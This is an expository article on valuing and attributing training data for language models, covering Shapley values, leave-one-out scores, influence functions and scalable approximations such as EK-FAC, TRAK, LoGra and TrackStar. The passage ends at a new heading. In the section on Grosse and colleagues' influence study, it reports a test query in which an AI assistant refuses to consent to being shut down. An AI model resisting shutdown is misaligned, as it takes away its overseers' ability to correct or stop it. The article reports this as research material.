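# Shapley values and influence functions for valuing training data, and their limited effect on language models

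## What it means to put a value on training data

Data valuation gives each training example or dataset a number for how much it contributed to a model's performance. A closely related field, data attribution, tries to estimate which training examples shaped a particular output or behaviour of the model. The two fields share most of their methods, chiefly the Shapley value and the influence function. The Shapley value comes from game theory and divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. The influence function comes from statistics and measures how far a single observation can move an estimate. Researchers first applied these tools to small models that classified images or predicted disease, and have since worked extensively on reducing the computation they need so that they can be used on large language models. Whether that work has improved language models much is disputed.

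### How a training example changes a model

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text before it. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. The training loss measures how badly the model predicts its training text. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss.

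The gradient determines the direction of the adjustment. It has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. At every step, the training program computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Because a training example affects the finished model only through these gradients, many valuation methods compare the gradients of two texts rather than their wording.

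Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict a huge and general body of text, mostly web pages, books and code. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage that follows, on a much smaller set assembled for a particular purpose, such as instructions paired with good answers. A fine-tuning set may hold a few thousand examples, so a research team can retrain on it many times with different parts missing, which nobody can do with a whole pretraining corpus.

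### Utility, marginal contribution and the trouble with copies

A training example has value only relative to some measure of model performance. Researchers define that measure with a utility function U. For any subset S of the full training set D, U(S) is the performance of a model trained only on S, for instance its accuracy on validation examples outside D.

The marginal contribution of an example z to a subset S is the change in utility when z joins S:

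U(S ∪ {z}) − U(S)

The leave-one-out value of z is the change in utility when z leaves the full training set:

U(D) − U(D \ {z})

The leave-one-out value of z is therefore its marginal contribution to one particular subset, the rest of the dataset. Leave-one-out testing goes back to Cook's 1977 work, according to the survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022). It is the obvious way to value an example, but it fails in a very simple case.

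Suppose a dataset holds two copies of the same document, and the model's accuracy is 0.8 with one or both copies and 0.5 with neither. Removing either copy alone leaves accuracy at 0.8, so each copy has a leave-one-out value of 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Yet the two together are worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. An engineer who deleted every example with a leave-one-out value of zero would delete both copies, and accuracy would fall to 0.5. A company that paid for data by leave-one-out value would pay nothing for the document, even though 0.3 of the model's accuracy depended on it.

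The arithmetic is correct, but a marginal contribution depends on the subset the document is added to. A copy contributes 0.3 to a dataset that lacks the document and nothing to one that already has it. The leave-one-out value measures only the second case.

Web text is full of repeats and near-paraphrases, so many documents in a large corpus have others that can stand in for them. The size of the corpus also makes individual documents harder to value. In *Scalability vs. Utility*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied stable learning algorithms, whose results barely change when any single training point is removed. They proved upper limits on the leave-one-out and Shapley values for these algorithms, and both limits shrink towards zero as the training set grows. The leave-one-out limit shrinks faster, so leave-one-out values stop distinguishing good examples from bad ones sooner.

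### Where the two tools came from

The leave-one-out value misses the worth of overlapping examples, and computing it requires a new training run for every example. The Shapley value addresses the overlap, and the influence function addresses the retraining.

The Shapley value is the older of the two. Lloyd Shapley (1953), in *A value for n-person games*, wanted to put a number on the prospect of playing a game and showed that three simple axioms determine that number uniquely. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gave a plainer description in which the players line up in random order and each player's value is their expected marginal worth to those who came before.

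One of the 1967 examples has the same structure as the two copies. Some players own a right-hand glove and others a left-hand glove. A pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless. With two right gloves and one left glove, removing either right glove still leaves a pair, so each has a leave-one-out value of zero. Shapley's calculation gives each right-glove owner about 17 cents and the left-glove owner about 67 cents. The right-glove owners get something because each one's glove completes the pair in some orders of arrival.

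Influence functions began as a way to study robustness, meaning how well a statistic withstands errors in data. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, analysed what the abstract calls "essentially the first derivative of an estimator", which is how quickly a statistic changes as one possible observation is given slightly more weight. A single extreme error can shift an ordinary mean by any amount, but it can shift a trimmed mean, which discards the extremes before averaging, only by a limited amount.

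Machine learning researchers took up both ideas in the late 2010s. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) sought to explain a model's predictions by asking how they would change if a given training point had been absent. Retraining once per point was far too slow, so they estimated the change from the gradients and curvature of the loss. The influence function approximates the leave-one-out value without retraining, but it largely has the same problem with copies. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, date the surge of work in their field from Koh and Liang's paper.

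Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, treated training examples as the players in a cooperative game and the model's performance as the payoff. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) did the same in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*. Ghorbani and Zou published the final version of their paper as *Data Shapley*, and the method is now known by that name.

They also compared it with the leave-one-out value on three datasets that contained mislabelled examples, using a different model for each. They inspected the examples from the lowest score upwards. With Shapley scores, they found the mislabelled examples early in all three cases. Leave-one-out values worked reasonably well with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, but only about as well as inspection in random order with the other two models.

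### One score, three questions

Ghorbani and Zou motivate their method with a medical example. A thousand patients each supply their medical history and whether a doctor has diagnosed them with heart disease. Someone trains a small neural network on these records and measures its accuracy on other patients. Ghorbani and Zou ask how much each patient should be paid for their data. They say there is no universal answer, because a record's value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance metric and the rest of the training data. For example, the values may change if the task becomes predicting the age at which heart disease starts.

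The same paper also uses the score to find bad labels, drop records that hurt the model, and decide which new patients to recruit. Later work has continued to use one score for several purposes. *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the applications into pricing, selection, weighting and attribution, all of which use the same formula. A single score is often used to answer three questions that are worth separating.

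The question "What contributed to this model?" is about one particular model's past. The answer is a counterfactual that describes how the model would have differed if its training data had differed in some stated way.

The data that has contributed most to a model is not necessarily what the developer should train on next, as Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*. Data that helped to form an ability may add little once the model has learned from it, and data that has contributed almost nothing so far may become useful after the model has acquired the prerequisites. For example, arithmetic primers might account for most of a model's ability to add, but training on a thousand more might waste computing time.

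*Who should be paid, and how much?* Payment raises questions of fairness and incentives, which the other two questions do not involve. If two people own the two copies in the earlier example, someone has to decide how they split the credit, because measuring accuracy alone does not settle it. Anyone who pays by the score also has a reason to want it low. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) showed in a small language model that a developer can lower the scores of paid authors with ordinary further training, without changing the authors' data or the scoring rule. Some owners may not want money. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a free-to-use dataset whose owner may be satisfied with public acknowledgement.

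A method can do well on one of these questions and badly on another, so showing that a score is useful for explanation, for example, does not show that it is useful for choosing data.

### Top-k selection and the random baseline

The question of what to train on next is the easiest to test, because one can train on the chosen data and see how the model performs. Data selection is the task of choosing which part of a pool of candidate data to train on. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) formulate it in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* as the problem of finding the subset of a given size k with the highest utility. Solving this directly would mean training a model on every subset of that size, which is impractical because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 examples from 100. The usual shortcut is top-k selection, which scores every example once and keeps the k with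 the highest scores.

This shortcut assumes that a subset with a high total score will also have high utility, which may not hold for the two copies. The best choice is to keep one of them, but they are identical, so any sensible score ranks them equally, and top-k selection will keep both or drop both unless the cut-off happens to fall between them.

The baseline for every selection method is random selection, which draws the k examples from the pool by chance. It takes almost no computation, and it is harder to beat than it sounds because a random draw roughly preserves the pool's mix of topics and styles, whereas a scoring method can end up with many examples of one favoured kind. In one experiment, Ghorbani and Zou added patients from a pool of 2,000 candidates to a disease-prediction dataset in order of estimated value, and the model improved faster than when they added patients at random.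 But Wang and colleagues found the wider literature split, with some studies reporting large gains for Data Shapley over random selection and others reporting none.

Scoring also uses computing time that could have gone to more training on randomly chosen data. Matlin and colleagues want every method for selecting pretraining data to be compared at equal total computing time, including the time spent scoring the data, training on it, and discovering the selection rule.

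### Why language models make the problem hard

Valuing training data is much harder for a language model than for a classifier of heart patients, most obviously because the corpus is so large. Developers pretrain large models on trillions of tokens, and removing one document usually changes the model less than using a different random seed would. The effect that the leave-one-out value is supposed to measure is therefore lost in the variation between training runs.

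Shapley values also take a long time to compute. An exact value for n examples requires the utility of all 2^n subsets, and Lin and colleagues note that a single utility evaluation can take anywhere from hours to months. Sampling only some of the subsets helps to a limited extent. When Wu and colleagues tried the sampling methods of Ghorbani and Zou, they could value about a thousand points for simple models such as logistic regression, but the methods did not finish in reasonable time on larger datasets or deep networks.

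Pretraining often shows the model each document only once. The mathematics that Koh and Liang borrowed assumes that the model's parameters minimize the training loss, but a pretraining run stops when its budget runs out, well before reaching that minimum. The effect of a document may also depend on whether it appeared early or late in training.

These obstacles make the scores hard to check as well as to compute. Checking a score directly means retraining the model without the example and comparing the results, which Deng and colleagues describe as prohibitively expensive for large generative models. Researchers have therefore turned to indirect tests. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests how well attribution methods select training data, filter out toxic or biased examples, and trace factual statements to their sources.

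Some researchers think that choosing a language model's training data by valuation scores works better than choosing it at random, once the scores are practical to compute. Others reply that simpler methods, such as a word-matching search or a small quality classifier, work as well or better and cost less. A third view is that the scores are more useful for explaining a model's behavior and crediting the people whose data it learned from than for choosing training data.

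## How influence functions estimate an example's effect from gradients

An influence function estimates an example's leave-one-out value with a calculation on the trained model. It computes how fast the parameters would change if the example's weight in the training loss increased slightly, and it treats removing the example as a small decrease in that weight.

### From one example's weight to the test loss

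Let L(z, θ) be the loss on an example z when the parameters are θ. Training on n examples looks for the parameters θ̂ with the lowest average loss:

θ̂ = argmin (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Koh and Liang add a small extra weight ε to one example z, so that the best parameters depend on ε:

θ̂(ε) = argmin [ (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ) ]

Setting ε to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to −1/n removes z by cancelling its share of the average. Extrapolating to −1/n from the rate at which θ̂(ε) changes near ε = 0 therefore gives an estimate of the effect of removing z without retraining.

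At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every value of ε

(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

The next step is to differentiate this equation with respect to ε and then set ε to 0. The first term changes only because the parameters move. The matrix that converts a small movement of the parameters into a change of the gradient is the Hessian H, which holds the second derivatives of the average loss. The second term contributes the gradient of z itself. That leaves

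H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and so dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The loss on a test example depends on ε only through the parameters. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the dot product of the test gradient with this shift:

dL(test)/dε = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

Here "train" stands for the example z, and the raised T marks the dot product. Multiplying the result by −1/n gives the predicted change in test loss if z is removed from the training set.

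The minus sign is a common source of confusion. Koh and Liang's expression is the rate at which the test loss rises as z gains weight, so a negative value means that z helps. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, read it that way. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, flip the sign and drop the constant 1/n, which gives the score

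∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

A positive value of this score means that removing the example would raise the test loss, so the example helps. Most work on language models uses this sign convention, and the scores below follow it.

The training gradient describes how strongly, and in which direction, an example pushes the parameters. It is small for examples the model already predicts well and large for those it predicts badly, so outliers can dominate a model, as Koh and Liang note. The test gradient gives the directions in which moving the parameters would change the test loss.

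The inverse Hessian converts the pull into a parameter shift, and it depends on the rest of the training data. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points. Suppose the average loss has curvature 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. A pull of size 1 shifts the parameters by only 0.1 in the first direction, where movement would sharply raise the loss on the other examples, and by 10 in the second.

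Koh and Liang showed that leaving out H⁻¹ gives misleading influence estimates, using a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 counted as helpful for a test image of a 7, and every 1 counted as harmful. With the full formula, many of the harmful images were 7s.

### A worked case: the mean of 1, 2 and 6

The mean of a list of numbers is a model with one parameter. Let the loss on a number x be ½(θ − x)². For the data 1, 2 and 6, the average loss is lowest at θ̂ = 3. The gradient for each number is θ̂ − x, which gives 2, 1 and −3, respectively. The second derivative is 1 everywhere, so H = 1.

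The predicted effect of removing the 6 is (1/3) × 1 × (−3) = −1, which would move the estimate from 3 to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The predicted change is in the right direction but only two thirds as large as the actual change.

The reweighted problem here has the exact solution θ̂(ε) = 3 + 3ε/(1 + ε), but the influence function omits the denominator and gives 3 + 3ε. At ε = −1/3 the denominator is 2/3, and omitting it accounts for the whole gap. The denominator appears because removing the 6 also removes its share of the curvature, so the loss on the remaining numbers has less curvature than H.

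With n numbers, the formula predicts a shift of (θ̂ − x)/n, and the true shift is (θ̂ − x)/(n − 1). These are far apart when n is 3 and almost equal when n is large. With a hundred copies each of 1, 2 and 6, the mean is still 3. The formula predicts that removing a single 6 will shift it by −0.01, and the true shift is −0.01003.

Predicting a test loss adds another approximation. Suppose the test value is 2, so the loss is 0.5 and the test gradient is 1. The predicted effect of removing the 6 from the original three numbers is then to change the test loss by −1, to −0.5, which is impossible for a squared loss. The true loss after retraining is 0.125. The chain rule approximates the curved loss with a straight line, which is accurate only for small changes. With 300 numbers, the predicted change is −0.01 and the true change is −0.00998.

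The scores for this test value are +2 for the training number 1, +1 for the 2, and −3 for the 6. The 1 scores higher than the 2, even though the test value is 2, because both numbers pull the current estimate of 3 down and the 1 pulls harder. An influence score measures an example's pull on the current model, so the example most similar to the test case may not have the highest score.

### What the derivation assumes, and why practitioners add damping

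A language model trains on so many examples that the difference between 1/n and 1/(n − 1) is negligible. The difficulties for language models come from the derivation's assumptions that the model has converged to a minimum, where the gradient is zero, and that H is invertible. Koh and Liang meet both conditions by assuming a loss that is twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point.

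Neural networks satisfy neither condition. Developers stop training before the minimum, and a large network usually has many parameter settings that fit the data equally well. The loss is flat along the directions that connect those settings. The Hessian's eigenvalues measure curvature along particular directions, so they are zero along the flat ones, and a matrix with a zero eigenvalue has no inverse. Away from a minimum, some eigenvalues can be negative, and the formula then gives a shift opposite to the pull along those directions.

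The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. This adds λ to every eigenvalue. Suppose the eigenvalue is 10 in a steep direction and 0.001 in a nearly flat one, and λ is 0.1. Damping then reduces the shift for a unit pull from 0.1 to 0.099 in the steep direction and from 1,000 to 9.9 in the flat one. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) interprets damping as a filter that multiplies each direction's contribution to the score by h/(h + λ), where h is its eigenvalue. In this example, the filter keeps 99% of the steep direction's contribution and 1% of the flat one's.

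Damping alone does not reliably fix negative eigenvalues, so researchers often also replace H with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, G. G keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs and treats the outputs as a linear function of the parameters. A language model's loss is convex in its outputs, though not in its parameters, so G never has negative eigenvalues and G + λI always has an inverse.

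These repairs change what the formula estimates. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) adopt an interpretation that Bae and others had published a year earlier, in which the damped formula approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model to give the example more weight, with a penalty for moving far from the current parameters or outputs. This quantity makes sense even for a model that has not converged, but it describes a local adjustment rather than a new training run. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect their estimates to miss changes that reorganize a model during training, such as the formation of new internal circuits. Only experiments can show how closely the estimates match real retraining.

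### Working without the full Hessian

For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 billion billion entries, which makes it impossible to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang compute H⁻¹∇L(test) without building H. Multiplying H for a single example by a vector takes about as much compute as a gradient, and a long series of such products converges on H⁻¹∇L(test). They then take the dot product of this vector with every training gradient. For a large model the method is slow, because the series can take thousands of steps and each test example needs its own series.

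Gradient similarity replaces H with the identity matrix. The score becomes the dot product of the two gradients, and scaling each gradient to length 1 first gives their cosine instead. This treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. In the example of the mean, H is 1, so the replacement changes nothing, but a neural network's loss curves sharply in many directions and is flat in many others.

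TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, reaches a similar formula by another route. When the training program takes a step on example z with learning rate η, it moves the parameters by −η∇L(z). To first order, this step lowers the test loss by η ∇L(test)·∇L(z). Adding up the steps at which the program used z gives

TracIn(z, test) = Σ ηₜ ∇L(test, θₜ)·∇L(z, θₜ)

where θₜ stands for the parameters at step t. In practice one computes the sum at a handful of saved checkpoints. TracIn needs neither convergence nor a Hessian, but it counts each step's immediate effect and ignores how later training might amplify or undo it.

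A datamodel uses no gradients. Ilyas and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2022, train many models on random subsets of the data and record each model's output on a test example. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which examples were present:

output(S) ≈ w₀ + Σ wᵢ, summed over the examples i in S

The weight wᵢ is the score of example i. Datamodels handle duplicates better than the leave-one-out value does. In the earlier example, two copies of a document together add 0.3 to accuracy, yet each has a leave-one-out value of zero. If each random subset includes each copy with probability one half, the fitted weight of each copy is 0.15. However, datamodels are impractical for pretraining because fitting the weights would require hundreds of pretraining runs.

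EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the curvature in a form that is practical to use. It starts from the Gauss–Newton Hessian and ignores interactions between layers, so the matrix splits into one block per layer. In a layer with M inputs and P outputs, the gradient at each token is the outer product of a vector of M input values and a vector of P output gradients. An older method, K-FAC, assumes that these two vectors vary independently, which lets it replace each block with an M-by-M matrix of how the inputs vary together and a P-by-P matrix of the same for the output gradients.

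With a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while the two tables have a million each. Inverting the tables separately is enough to invert the block. EK-FAC improves on K-FAC by going over the data again to measure the curvature along each direction the tables pick out, instead of inferring it from the independence assumption.

### Influence functions in models of up to 52 billion parameters

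Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto used EK-FAC for the first influence-function study of large language models. They studied four pretrained models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier influence work was an image classifier with 300 million parameters.

Each query consisted of a prompt and a completion, such as "The first President of the United States was" followed by "George Washington". They looked for the 512-token training sequences that most increased the log-probability of the completion. To save computation, they scored only the parameters in the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a model's weights.

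EK-FAC made the curvature fast to compute, but searching the whole corpus for one query would still require a gradient for every sequence, which takes about as much computation as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this computation. One was to narrow the candidates to 10,000 sequences per query with a variant of BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. This filter is biased against sequences that are related to the query in meaning but share few words with it.

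The other was query batching, which compresses query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory at once and can share a single pass over the training data. They used it to scan at least 10 million unfiltered sequences in most experiments. Since this was a small part of the corpus, they probably missed some sequences more influential than those they found.

Influence was concentrated, but not in a handful of documents. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* summarized the finding as a small fraction of the data making up most of the influence. If "small" means 1%, most of that range falls short of the claim, though Grosse and colleagues suspect that their measure understates the concentration.

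Individual sequences had small effects. An influence of 1 would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7, but values above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence reached 1 in the eight queries they plotted. They found no clear case of a model copying a training sequence, except for famous passages, where the top results always contained the exact text. They concluded that the answers they studied drew on many examples together.

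The most influential text was different in larger models. For a query in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down, the smallest model's top sequences merely shared phrases with the query, such as "continue existing". The largest model's top sequences included a science-fiction scene with the computer Hal and a story about a man close to death in a desert. English sequences had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish translations of a query in the smallest model, but their influence grew as the models got larger.

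Some of this depends on which sequences Grosse and colleagues chose to display. Sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens often looked irrelevant to the query, so the researchers used a threshold to exclude most of them. They do not know whether the influence of these sequences is real or an error of the method.

The most surprising result was that influence depended heavily on word order. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact that the model could not already know, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and measured how much various made-up training sentences would influence the model's ability to complete it. Reworded sentences kept a high influence as long as the name came after the description. When the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", the influence fell sharply, to the level of a sentence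 that contained the name without the office. This suggests that the remaining influence came only from the name. Similarly, for a query that translates English into Mandarin, putting the Mandarin before the English in the influential sequences cut their influence by at least a factor of ten.

Their proposed explanation is that a network represents text it has already read in its lower layers and forms its predictions in its upper layers. A sentence that begins with a name trains the model to read the name but does little to help it produce the name. They add that this finding is about influence functions, and that actual training might carry knowledge across word orders in ways a local estimate cannot capture.

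### Storing compressed gradients: TRAK, LoGra and TrackStar

Query batching handles several queries in one pass over the training data, but each new batch needs another pass. Saving the training gradients would avoid the extra passes, but the gradients are too large. One gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes even at half precision. Later methods therefore compress each gradient to a few thousand or tens of thousands of numbers, save the result, and answer new queries by searching the saved vectors.

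The compression is a random projection. Multiplying a gradient by a suitable random matrix gives a much shorter vector, and the dot products between the short vectors approximate those between the original gradients. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, projects every gradient this way and replaces the Hessian with the autocorrelation matrix of the projected gradients, which is small enough to invert. However, Choe and colleagues calculate that projecting an 8-billion-parameter model's gradients to about 4,000 dimensions would need a 128-terabyte projection matrix. TRAK uses specialized GPU code to avoid storing this matrix, but it still ran out of memory on 80-gigabyte GPUs when Choe and colleagues ran it on models with more than a billion parameters.

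LoGra, like K-FAC, uses the fact that a layer's gradient is a sum of products of an input vector and an output-gradient vector. It projects these two vectors separately and multiplies the shorter results together. This avoids forming the full gradient and shrinks the projection matrices from 128 terabytes to about 1 gigabyte.

Choe and colleagues compared LoGra with EK-FAC on Meta's open model Llama3-8B-Instruct, using a billion tokens of web text. Once the gradients were on disk, LoGra scored about 79,000 pairs of training and test examples per second on one A100 GPU, against 12.2 for EK-FAC, which they report as up to 6,500 times the throughput. LoGra used 15 gigabytes of GPU memory, and EK-FAC used 75. The stored gradients took up 3.5 terabytes.

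The 6,500-fold figure excludes LoGra's initial pass to compute and save the gradients, which takes about 60 GPU hours for a billion tokens at the reported speed. Scoring 256 queries would then take LoGra under two hours, while Choe and colleagues put EK-FAC's time for the same job at 11,300 hours. Including the initial pass, LoGra is about 185 times faster for the first batch of queries, and the speedup approaches 6,500-fold as later batches reuse the stored gradients. The comparison ran EK-FAC on four queries at a time and LoGra on 256. When LoGra also processed four at a time, it was about 130 times faster. In small-scale tests, it was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC.

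TrackStar applies the same idea to a whole pretraining corpus. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used it on an 8-billion-parameter model and all 160 billion tokens of its training text, with no filtering beforehand. It computes each score in five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the example's loss, summed over its tokens, for all parameters except the token embeddings.
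2. Divide each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, which the training program has already estimated. This stops a few unusually large entries from dominating.
3. Project the result to 65,536 dimensions.
4. Correct for curvature with an autocorrelation matrix that mixes gradients from the training data with gradients from the test queries.
5. Scale the vector to length 1, so that the score of a training example for a query is the cosine between their vectors.

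The mixed matrix in the fourth step is the main difference from TRAK. When all the queries follow one template, such as "X is located in the following country:", their gradients share large components that reflect the template. Without a correction, a search would return training text that mimics the template, whatever the fact. Mixing in the query gradients reduces the weight of about a thousand such components. The scaling in the fifth step prevents a few training examples with very large gradients from ranking as influential for every query. BM25 was still better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that change the model's prediction.

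The methods differ mainly in what they keep and in what each new query costs:

| Method | What it stores | Work before the first query | Work for each new query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | The final model | None | Gradients for the query and every candidate, unless saved |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints | None beyond saving them | The same gradients at every checkpoint |
| Datamodels | Outputs of many trained models, and one weight per example for each test example | Many training runs on random subsets | Running every trained model on the query and fitting a new formula |
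| EK-FAC | Two tables and a set of eigenvalues per layer (89 GB for Llama3-8B) | Two passes over data to fit the curvature | Fresh gradients for every candidate, shared within a batch |
| TRAK | One projected gradient per example and a small matrix | One gradient per example, plus a costly projection | One gradient and a vector search |
| LoGra | As for TRAK (3.5 TB per billion tokens) | One gradient per example, with a cheap projection | One gradient and a vector search |
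| TrackStar | 65,536 numbers per example (about 24 trillion for its corpus) | One gradient per example, plus a pass to fit the matrix | One gradient and a vector search, with a new matrix for each kind of task |

### Extensions since 2023

Sindlinger and colleagues report that a later study by Ruis and others applied EK-FAC to models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues themselves combine K-FAC with stored, projected gradients, so that the curvature correction and the compression happen in one step that takes little compute. This version has to drop the eigenvalue correction, which seems a small loss because K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked training sentences almost identically (a rank correlation of at least 0.97).

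Query batching fared worse in the same comparison. Its rankings correlated with those of the stored-gradient versions at only 0.20 to 0.75, although all approximate the same formula. Sindlinger and colleagues tested just 16 pairs of queries for each type of sentence, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that an example's rank can depend heavily on the implementation.

Fine-tuning allows another way to reduce the computation. Developers often fine-tune a model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Methods such as DataInf and LESS compute influence only for those added parameters, so the gradient vectors and curvature matrices are far smaller. Choe and colleagues point out that these methods do not work for pretraining, which changes all the weights.

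Other researchers have changed the quantity whose gradient they compute. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, observe that the gradient of the ordinary loss on a token is scaled by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives the token. If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, this factor makes the gradient from the token that states the fact 100 times smaller, and gradients from the rest of the document can easily outweigh it.

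They remove the factor by differentiating the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the loss. They also add up the scores of only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. On a benchmark of invented facts, the two changes raised the methods' recall of supporting documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

SOURCE, by Bae and colleagues, and MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom, avoid assuming that training has converged to a minimum by tracing how a change in an example's weight propagates through the steps of training. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, these methods promise a closer match to leave-one-out retraining but are hard to scale to many queries.

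## How Shapley values share out credit among training examples

An influence function estimates one marginal contribution, the effect of removing an example from the full training set. The Shapley value averages an example's marginal contributions to subsets of every size, so it also gives credit for what the example would have added if some of the other data had been missing. This solves the problem of the two copies that each looked worthless, but it requires a huge number of training runs. Much of the later research has tried to reduce that number or avoid retraining.

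### The formula

For a training set D of n examples and a utility function U, the Shapley value of an example z is

φ(z) = (1/n) Σ [U(S ∪ {z}) − U(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every subset S of D that does not contain z. |S| is the number of examples in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size that can be drawn from the other n − 1 examples. Dividing by C(n − 1, |S|) gives the average marginal contribution of z for each subset size, and the factor 1/n then averages over the n possible sizes, from 0 to n − 1.

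In Shapley's glove game, one player owns a left glove, two players each own a right glove, and a pair is worth a dollar. A player's Shapley value is the average of what they add to groups of zero, one and two other players. The left-glove owner adds nothing to an empty group and a dollar to any group of one or two, so the average is two thirds of a dollar. A right-glove owner also adds nothing to an empty group. Joining a group of one adds a dollar if its member holds the left glove and nothing otherwise, which averages 50 cents. Joining both other players adds nothing, because they already have a pair. The right-glove owner's Shapley value is therefore about 17 cents.

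The Shapley value gives every subset size equal total weight, so a subset counts for less when there are more subsets of its size. In a set of 20 examples, there is one empty subset that z can join and 92,378 subsets of nine, so the empty subset counts as much as all the subsets of nine combined.

Shapley's description of players lining up in random order gives the same values. In a random line, z is equally likely to stand in any position, and the players ahead of z are equally likely to be any subset of that size. This equivalence is useful because a computer can easily shuffle the training examples but cannot go through every subset of them.

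### The four axioms

Shapley's 1953 axioms usually appear today as a list of four:

- Null player: an example that changes the utility of no subset has a value of zero.
- Symmetry: two examples that add the same amount to every subset containing neither of them have equal values.
- Linearity: if the utility is a weighted sum of two other utilities, the value is the same weighted sum of the two values. An example's value for a whole test set is therefore the sum of its values for the individual test questions, if the utility adds up in the same way.
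- Efficiency: the values of all the examples add up to U(D) − U(∅), the total gain from training on the full set rather than on nothing.

The Shapley value is the only formula that satisfies all four.

In the example of the two copies, if the rest of the dataset is always present, the copies are the only players. Adding copy A raises accuracy by 0.3 when copy B is absent and by 0 when B is present. A's Shapley value is the average, 0.15, and B's is the same. The axioms give this answer directly, because symmetry makes the two values equal and efficiency makes them add up to 0.3. With five copies, each would get 0.06.

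The leave-one-out value satisfies the other three axioms but not efficiency. It treats the two copies equally, but gives them a total of 0 when there is 0.3 to share. In the first version of their paper, Ghorbani and Zou listed conditions corresponding to the null player, symmetry and linearity axioms, and wrongly stated that the leave-one-out value fails them. They also stated that these conditions determine the Shapley formula up to a constant multiple, but many different formulas satisfy them.

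Efficiency matters when dividing a fixed sum of money, because the shares need to add up to that sum, although the choice of utility function still leaves them partly arbitrary. It isn't needed for finding bad data, which requires only a ranking.

### Why exact values need a model for every subset

Each marginal contribution compares two trained models, one with the example and one without it. Computing exact values for all n examples therefore requires training a model on each of the 2^n subsets. With 20 examples and one minute per training run, that takes about two years. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Local Shapley*, note that the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a difficult search problem, so nobody expects to find a fast exact method that works for every utility function.

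One way around the problem is to have fewer players, by treating each dataset or data supplier as a player instead of each example. *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) does this for preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. Developers use such data to adjust a language model's behaviour after pretraining. Valuing five sources directly would need 31 training runs, one for each non-empty combination.

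Tamine and colleagues showed that five runs would be enough if each run reached its exact optimum. For a family of common training methods, each source would then change the log-probability of an answer by an amount that does not depend on the other sources, apart from a constant shared by all answers to the same prompt. Adding these changes to the base model's log-probability would give the log-probability under any combination of sources, up to that constant. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the reconstruction is only approximate. The values they computed for the same sources also depended on which reward model they used to score the quality of answers.

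### Estimating the values by sampling

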